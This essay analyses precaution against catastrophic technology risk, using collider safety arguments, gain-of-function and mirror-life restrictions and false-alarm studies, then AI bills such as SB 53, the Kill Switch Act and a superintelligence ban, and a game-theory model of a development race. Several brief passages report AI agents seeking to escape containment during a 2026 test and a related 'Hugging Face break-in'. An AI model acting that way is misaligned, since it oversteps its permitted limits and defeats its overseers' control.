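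The calculation was right, but Los Alamos got a later one wrong. In 1954 the laboratory expected the Castle Bravo bomb to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, and it produced 15 million. The designers understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the test as an example of expert modelling that failed even though everyone knew the stakes were high.

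### The chance that the argument is wrong

Particle colliders raised similar fears. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island started operating in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008. Critics suggested that a collision might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more strange matter. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying it.

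Physicists put numbers on some of these risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, describes a safety team that found a probability of disaster below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this a comfortable margin. After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, the team revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk was acceptable. Both figures are upper limits under very cautious assumptions, not estimates of the actual risk. Even so, "comfortable" was a poor description, because a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 6.5 billion people means 1.3 million expected deaths.

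Other estimates were far lower. One paper put the risk from strange matter at RHIC below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and his co-authors argue that nobody should take such a number at face value, because it gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

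where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

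A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The RHIC paper's argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

The safety argument for RHIC had a gap, but correcting it gave no reason to think the collider was dangerous. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if cosmic rays had destroyed most planets, only people on the surviving ones could ask the question, and they would all find that their own planet had survived. After accounting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk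 below one in a trillion per year.

This points to the weakest part of the method, the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and his co-authors admit is the hardest number to estimate. If a safety argument is flawed, people only return to what they would have believed without it, and many physicists would say that this was already very reassuring. The formula still casts doubt on extreme claims. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the LHC's safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is even a 1 in 100 chance that the assessment contains an error, that figure is almost no guide to the actual risk.

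A safety conclusion is much more reliable when independent arguments support it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC's reviewers argued that any black hole should evaporate at once, that one that didn't should be unable to lose its electric charge, and that if both points were wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

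The reviews cost little and delayed neither collider by much. Opponents of the LHC sued, but no court stopped it, and both colliders have run without disaster.

For AI, the formula matters mainly when somebody claims that the risk is tiny, since it makes almost no difference to an estimate of 10 per cent. Suppose a developer's safety case put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, the aviation figure that Huw Price suggested as an upper limit. If the case had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 1 in 100,000. Safety cases for AI are much newer than particle physics, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of error seems too low.

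### Gain-of-function research

Around 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, while critics feared an altered virus could escape and start one. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. The pause followed accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, but no known outbreak had come from such experiments.

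The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals one at a time, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. Officials lifted the pause because they had agreed on who would judge each case, whereas biologists at Asilomar and afterwards relaxed their restraint because they had learned more about the hazard. Agreeing on who decides is a legitimate way to end a pause, but it leaves the original disagreement unresolved.

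The disagreement returned after COVID-19. An executive order suspended federally funded work again in May 2025, and the U.S. government issued its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) in July 2026. According to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review, the policy replaces four earlier frameworks and moves from lists of regulated germs to a judgement about risk. It bars federal money for research that has a substantial chance of producing any of seven outcomes, such as helping a germ spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. Research that might produce one of these outcomes can go ahead if an independent body reviews it and recommends approval. A scientist whose work unexpectedly falls into the barred category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

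The policy has large gaps. It does not stop privately funded research, and the government says it needs further legislation to do so. It also allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or institution on a list of concern.

Experts disagree about how much harm comes from restricting gain-of-function research. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson replies in *More tedium to call out* that the research was supposed to predict the next pandemic virus, and nobody predicted COVID-19. One missed pandemic is weak evidence that the research has no value, but its defenders have not measured the harm done by the first pause. After a decade of argument, there is still little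 evidence about whether that pause was worthwhile.

### Mirror life

The closest parallel to AI is the mirror organism, a technology that does not exist yet. Many of life's molecules could come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms.

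In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million for work on designing and building mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The biochemist Kate Adamala was among the researchers who hoped to make one, but by December 2024 she had changed her mind. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) called for a wide discussion of the dangers and recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that they would be safe.

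The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* summarises the reasoning in a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could retrieve it.

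A mirror bacterium might be less dangerous than feared. It would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so scientists are inferring its behaviour from experiments on molecules and natural bacteria.

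The signatories of a later joint statement, quoted by Think Global Health, hold that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. This is the strong version of the precautionary principle, and it raises the familiar question of how anyone could show that mirror life is safe without creating it. Biologists can partly answer this by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. If immune systems recognised these molecules well, one of the main reasons to fear mirror life would weaken.

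Little has been lost through restraint so far. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who oppose mirror organisms want that work to continue. Even people who disagree about gain-of-function research can agree that mirror organisms should not be made. Wain-Hobson, who opposes gain-of-function research, quotes a June 2026 paper by Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who defend it. They ask whether an experiment addresses a serious threat, whether experts have weighed it properly and whether its risks can be reduced, and they conclude that making mirror organisms fails this test.

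The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it. The same month, the research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life worldwide. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's main arguments are that there would be few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as someone first succeeds. In September, scientists and regulators met in Singapore to discuss mirror life.

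Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say much the same about superintelligence as RAND does about mirror life. But the scientists best placed to build a mirror cell are among those asking for restraint, and they expect that building one would take at least a decade. They can also clearly distinguish a molecule from an organism that reproduces. Nobody has found a comparable line between useful and dangerous AI systems, and the same abilities may make a model both valuable and dangerous.

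### How often has caution been mistaken?

A few famous cases cannot show how often precaution is justified. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two large collections of case studies, concentrates on warnings that governments and companies ignored. The first volume, from 2001, covered 14 hazards. One was asbestos, which has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from a single type of cancer, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Another was overfishing, which destroyed fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland. The second volume added lead in petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and the insecticide DDT. In its cases of harm to health, the agency found more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

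These histories are strong evidence that institutions often respond too slowly. They give less support for acting before any harm occurs, because the early warnings about hazards such as asbestos came from people who were already ill.

The agency also looked for mistakes in the other direction. For the first volume it invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but its editors judged none of them suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 regulations or scares that critics had called false alarms. They confirmed only four:

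- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and it did not.
- In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which they wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- American regulators were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and keeps food fresh for longer.

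The count of 4 false alarms in 88 cases is correct, but not all of the other 84 alarms were shown to be justified. About a third of the cases were real risks. In another third the science was still unsettled, and the rest did not meet the definition of a false alarm for other reasons, such as no regulator having acted. Among the roughly 33 cases where it was clear whether the danger was real, about one in eight was a false alarm. This is not the error rate of precaution in general, because the list contains only cases that somebody had complained about.

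The definition also required that regulators had acted and that there was at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. A commentator for Cambridge Network, a business association, objected that this confidence level was the authors' subjective judgement and that the definition excluded most alleged false alarms. For example, the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine did not count because no government withdrew the vaccine, even though many frightened parents refused it.

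Critics would add genetically modified crops to the list. Major scientific reviews have found no good evidence that approved crops are less safe to eat than conventional ones, but European rules have kept farmers from growing most of them. Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A to poor children, became public in 2000. The Philippines was the first country to approve it for commercial planting, in 2021. Technical problems caused part of that delay. The agency's second volume treats modified crops as an emerging issue rather than a settled false alarm.

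Nuclear power is harder to classify. Critics say that fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped construction in the United States and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that reactor orders had collapsed before the accident, mainly because of high costs and weak demand for electricity, and that radioactive waste was a separate concern. They are probably right that fear was not the main cause. Avoiding nuclear power may still have been unwise, since coal kills far more people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution.

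Successful precautions can also look like false alarms. Late Lessons considered the millennium bug, a fault that might have made computers misread dates in the year 2000, as a possible case of needless caution. Programmers spent years repairing software, and little went wrong, which could mean either that the danger never existed or that the programmers removed it.

During the swine flu scare, one member of the vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials privately rejected this because distribution took too long. In 1957, people had received only about a quarter of the doses when a flu epidemic arrived. The government instead began a vaccination program with a planned cost of $135 million. It vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died from side effects.

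A low number of false alarms is not necessarily a good sign. Where a disaster would be 20 times as bad as needless restraint, a regulator at the break-even point should expect 20 false alarms for every real danger. If false alarms are as rare as Hansen and Tickner believe, regulators have probably been too reluctant to restrict technologies, at least where the possible harm was severe.

All these collections suffer from selection bias. The European Environment Agency chose its cases on the advice of its own editors and experts, and most of the writers had long been involved in the subject. Critics of regulation choose their examples just as freely. When people abandon a technology early, there is little evidence of what it would have done. The historical record also can't include a technology that destroyed humanity, because nobody would have been left to record it.

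### What is different about AI

The earlier cases are most relevant to AI where the conditions were similar. The table compares them on commercial pressure, how many people could have gone ahead with the technology, and how easy it was to contain.

| Technology | Who could go ahead | Commercial pressure at the time | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly university laboratories | Slight | Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria |
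| Large colliders | A few publicly funded laboratories | Almost none | Impossible if the fears were right |
| Gain-of-function research | Specialist virus laboratories | Slight | High-security laboratories, where accidents still happen |
| Mirror life | No one yet | Slight for organisms, greater for molecules | Perhaps impossible after an escape |
| Frontier AI | Several companies in more than one country | Very strong | Possible until a model escapes or someone copies its weights |

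Commercial pressure is probably the biggest difference between the biologists' halt and a pause in AI development. The biologists who halted their experiments in 1974 gave up some months of research but no sales. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976, after the halt had ended. AI companies would give up income from products that millions of people use, and their investors expect growth. So the voluntary restraint at Asilomar is weak evidence that AI companies would hold back for long without a law.

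The number of actors makes less difference than it may seem. Far more laboratories could splice DNA in 1974 than can afford to train a frontier model today, so the developers of the largest models should be easier to find than those laboratories were. That advantage fades as training methods improve and smaller developers catch up.

AI is easier to contain than bacteria in one respect, because a company can switch off a model on its own machines, while bacteria that reach the soil cannot be shut down. However, the Asilomar biologists could use bacteria that would probably die if they escaped, and AI developers have no real equivalent. A stolen model runs just as well on any computers with enough of the right chips. Unlike bacteria, AI agents can also look for a way out of containment, as OpenAI's agents did in a test environment in July 2026.

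## What do AI laws demand before harm has occurred?

A law can impose restraint that AI companies would not choose for themselves, but legislators usually want evidence of harm before they pass one. In the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which some 30 governments backed, Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts call this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but one that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. The experts add that some risks emerge in leaps. For example, cheating with AI in schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within about a year. Teachers could adapt afterwards only because the harm from cheating is recoverable.

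### What counts as evidence

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, argues that policymakers should not limit themselves to harms already observed. It also counts simulations, attacks by testers and comparisons with other industries as evidence. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

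The nuclear example shows that a prediction can be good evidence when it rests on a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory for advanced AI. The history of tobacco supports the report's recommendations better. Cigarette companies knew a great deal about the harm their products did and hid what they knew from the public. Chayes and her colleagues therefore want developers to disclose more, outsiders to test models, and the law to protect employees who report dangers.

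In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that if a government will regulate only after it sees strong evidence, AI developers have a reason not to look for any. Developers hold most of the relevant data, pay for much of the research and decide what to publish. The paper proposes 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

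Events in 2026 support the case for disclosure rules, since other companies found and disclosed their own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. These rules are worth having whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, because they cost little and both sides of the debate need the information. But they don't tell a government what to do if the evidence it collects is still inconclusive.

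Opponents of precaution think even modest rules tend to grow. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that restricting AI because of speculative harms makes it slower to develop and more expensive to use. They prefer the innovation principle. They think most new technologies benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and add safeguards for specific problems as they appear.

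This is a good argument about most uses of AI. A hospital that waits years for a tool to read scans goes without its benefits, and it can stop using a bad tool. But the argument relies on what is usually true of technologies, and advocates of restraint are worried about an exception. If one technology in a thousand could cause irreversible harm, most would still be harmless, but a policy based on that fact would fail to guard against the dangerous one.

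A second objection is that legislators have copied precautionary rules from the wrong products. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, gives medicines as the model. As well as proving a new drug safe before selling it, a drug company must keep watching for side effects afterwards. AEI argues that the European Union's AI Act applies a similar method, designed for older "big data" systems, to language models that it does not suit. It recommends separate rules for particular applications instead. (Its account of Europe's liability rules is out of date, because the European Commission dropped the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.)

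Rules for applications make sense where the application determines the harm, as it does in medicine or lending. They would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test, before anyone had applied the model to anything. They also cannot stop someone from stealing a model's weights.

### Disclosure, testing and permission

Almost no AI law works like drug approval. The table lists the main measures, starting with the least demanding for developers.

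| Measure | What a developer must do in advance | What could stop a model | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing enforceable | Signed in September, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | No power to block a release | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No power to block a release | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
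| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Test the model, then assess and reduce its risks | The Commission can have it withdrawn | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep a way to shut the system down | An order from the Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo audits and assessments | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Get permission to develop and approval to release | Lack of permission or approval | In committee in both chambers |

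California came close to enacting a stricter law. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models, before training began, to write a safety protocol and ensure they could fully shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The bill still fell well short of the strong version of the precautionary principle, because the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state's attorney general would have had to persuade a court that it had judged wrongly.

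Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI's capabilities were heading, and that request led to the California report.

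SB 53, which he signed a year later, follows the report closely. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report on each new frontier model when they release it, send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A company may write a weak framework as long as it publishes and follows it. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's yearly revenue.

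New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be amended to closely match California's law, though New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Both states ended up with a duty to disclose but without the proposed ban on unreasonably risky releases, which neither governor accepted.

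The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. A model above the Act's computing threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, guard against theft and report serious incidents. A developer that thinks its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold can argue for an exemption. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, but only on whether the extra duties apply.

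A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to go ahead only if the model stays within it. The Commission can question the level they choose. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a developer does not need a licence to train a model in Europe, and nobody has to certify that the model is safe before it goes on sale.

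Requiring disclosure and assessment is much weaker than requiring proof of safety, but no developer could provide that proof today. A disclosure law also lets courts and journalists hold a company to what it has reported. However, the report can come too late to prevent a release, because a company can satisfy the law by publishing an honest report about a dangerous model on the day it releases the model.

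### The federal proposals of 2026

The Trump administration opposes any licence-like requirement for AI. After the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, the president called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before a company releases a new model but includes national security measures.

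The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The auditor could still be useful if the companies publish what it finds. But financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards, and no comparable standard exists for the safety of a frontier model.

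Members of Congress have proposed stronger laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, would require audits and assessments that depend on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to do the assessments. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government would bear the burden of proof, and "imminent" sets a high standard. Officials who suspected a danger, or who knew of one that could take years to develop, might have no power to act.

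The bill could also weaken state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, but she had not published its text by 26 November. California and New York have acted while Congress has not, so if Congress replaced their laws with a weaker standard, AI developers would be less restrained than before.

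An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would do more to address the evidence dilemma. It would set up a federal testing programme for systems above a computing threshold, so that the government could make decisions "on the basis of empirical testing". Casper and his colleagues want this kind of measure, but the government would be relying on tests that cannot yet show that a model is safe.

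#### A switch to turn AI off

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system able to cause catastrophic harm.

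If a company never receives an order, this precaution costs it little more than maintaining the switch, so by the break-even formula a small chance of disaster would justify the requirement. The penalties are far larger than California's, at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill has gaps, though, and may not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that companies would have to report only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems they offer to others. The break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Drafters have a reason to exclude tests, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a regulator does not need a report every time they succeed. Ending the exclusion as soon as a model reaches a real outside system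 would address both concerns.

According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system only if it took more than $100 million of computing to train and brought in at least $500 million the year before for a company that offers it to others. A new model has no revenue from the year before, so on this reading the bill would miss it in its first months on the market, when people know least about it. A switch also offers no protection once somebody has stolen or published the weights.

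#### A ban and a pause

In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced what would be the strictest AI law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI below that level. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Until then, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that used at least 10²⁵ operations, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

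After the pause, companies would need permission to develop such systems and approval before deploying them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its authorisation to operate.

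Of the measures in the table, only this bill puts the burden of proof on the developer before training starts. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it, the engineer speaking for himself. Their support is evidence that some people who build AI also worry about catastrophe, but a handful of endorsements is weak evidence of what most AI researchers think.

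Deciding what to ban is the hard part. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued with their first announcement on 3 September, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that existing models already qualify. The bill they introduced three weeks later narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, their press release as reprinted by Orlando Advocate.

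Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. This is the danger people fear, but no test can detect that capability, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that a particular model had it. The pause is easier to enforce because it depends on computing power, which officials can check.

The pause would also need changes. If the ban on modifying and fine-tuning has no exceptions, it would prevent a developer from fixing a newly discovered fault in a model that people already use. The pause ends when officials have been hired and rules written, whether or not AI has become safer. The American government similarly ended its 2014 pause on gain-of-function research once it had a procedure for judging each case. A president who disliked the law could prolong the AI pause by leaving the department half-staffed, or end it early by approving weak rules.

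The sponsors of the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence base their case largely on harm that has already occurred. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the summer's break-ins. It also cites old promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their systems became too dangerous, and claims that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That claim is overstated, because OpenAI had already paused some training in August. The sponsors' objection that each company decides for itself when its promise applies is stronger.

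None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. The shutdown bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the session ended. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won the House in November's elections, and Common Dreams reports that Sanders has urged "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

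### Does international law already require precaution?

Some lawyers think governments have less choice than these debates suggest. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The three law professors, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reason as follows:

1. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but experts generally accept that the chance is not zero.
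2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it binds states even if they have signed no treaty about AI.
3. The principle has grown beyond the environment and now covers any threat to humanity's existence.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as not to kill them.
5. States must therefore regulate AI now, despite the uncertainty.

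Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration removes an excuse for delaying a measure, but it does not establish that a state owed anyone that measure. Druzin and colleagues sensibly use the right to life to establish that duty.

Their evidence of danger is weaker than it looks. They write that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or more. But that survey asked people whether they agreed with a statement, not what odds they would give, and the 10 per cent figure comes from a different survey. The mistake matters little here because the argument needs only a chance above zero. That low threshold is itself a weakness, since almost any new technology has some chance of ending humanity, and a duty that covered them all would give governments no guidance.

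The most doubtful claim is that precaution is binding law. Druzin and colleagues concede that the principle's exact legal contours "remain debated". Judges have mostly avoided the question. In a 1998 dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle was part of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay about a shared river, but did not reverse the burden of proof. A chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal gave the principle more support in 2011, when it saw a trend towards making precaution customary law. The United States has long called precaution an "approach", partly to avoid conceding that it is a legal rule.

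All these cases concerned health or the environment. Extending the principle to AI is reasonable as policy, because the argument for acting before harm is proven does not depend on the kind of harm. Showing that states have accepted the extension as law would require evidence such as treaties or official statements that treat precaution against AI as an obligation. Most governments have so far signed declarations and voluntary codes, which suggests that they wanted to avoid binding obligations.

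The right to life is better established, but it may not cover AI catastrophes. The UN committee that oversees the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. A court could accept, based on tests of AI models, that an engineered pandemic is foreseeable, but reject a takeover by superintelligence as too speculative. States also owe these duties mainly to people within their own jurisdiction, whereas an AI catastrophe could start in one country and kill people in every other. China, one of the two leading AI powers, has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

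The law no longer ignores the danger, contrary to what Druzin and colleagues suggest when they write that the EU's AI Act does not directly confront human extinction. The Act's preamble mentions problems of controlling AI and aligning it with human intent, and the code of practice lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess. SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe. A state accused of doing nothing could point to laws like these.

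Even if every step of the legal argument succeeded, it would not establish how much a state must do. A duty to take precautions against AI catastrophe could require a worldwide ban, or California's disclosure rules might satisfy it. A government would still have to weigh costs and probabilities to choose.

A court is most likely to take up the question through an advisory opinion, which is not binding. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what duties states have to one another over climate change, and in July 2025 the judges answered that states are legally required to prevent significant harm to the climate. The Assembly could ask the same about AI. But the judges in the climate case could draw on decades of scientific assessments that governments had approved line by line, and no comparable agreement exists on whether AI could end humanity.

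## Does restraint work if competitors carry on?

Restraint by one company may achieve little if a competitor builds the same system a few months later. Each company training frontier models could prefer that nobody raced and still race because it expects the others to.

### A race between two developers

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can show how this happens. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back. If they make the same choice, they split the market and earn 5 each. If only one races, it earns 9 and the other earns 1. A race by one developer carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each of them 100. If both race, they cut corners and the chance rises to 7.5 per cent. Subtracting the expected losses gives this table, in which all the numbers are invented:

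| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −4, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets −4 | A gets −2.5, B gets −2.5 |

Two competitors, A and B, both do best if both hold back. But if A expects B to race, A loses less by racing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and chase a hare.

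A's choice therefore depends on trust. Let t be the probability that B holds back, p the chance of disaster if one developer races, and 1.5p the chance if both do. With the payoffs above, holding back is the better choice when

t > 0.08/p − 1

At a risk of 5 per cent, A should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent confident that B will too. At 6 per cent, 33 per cent confidence is enough. Above 8 per cent, A should hold back whatever B does. Below 4 per cent, A should race even if B is certain to hold back, although both would still be better off if neither raced. A rise of a few percentage points in developers' estimates of the risk can therefore turn a race into a pause, but only if both developers raise their estimates. If A puts the risk at 6 per cent and B puts it at 3, B will race, and if A knows this, A will too.

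Verification also makes a large difference. Suppose each developer has a 50 per cent chance of discovering that the other is racing, early enough to join in without losing ground. At a risk of 5 per cent, the confidence A needs then falls from 60 to 15 per cent. Verification can even sustain a pause at a risk of 3 per cent, where each developer would otherwise be tempted to cheat. Honesty yields 5, while cheating yields 6 if nobody notices and 0.5 if the other developer finds out and joins the race. Cheating is therefore the worse choice once the chance of discovery is above about 18 per cent.

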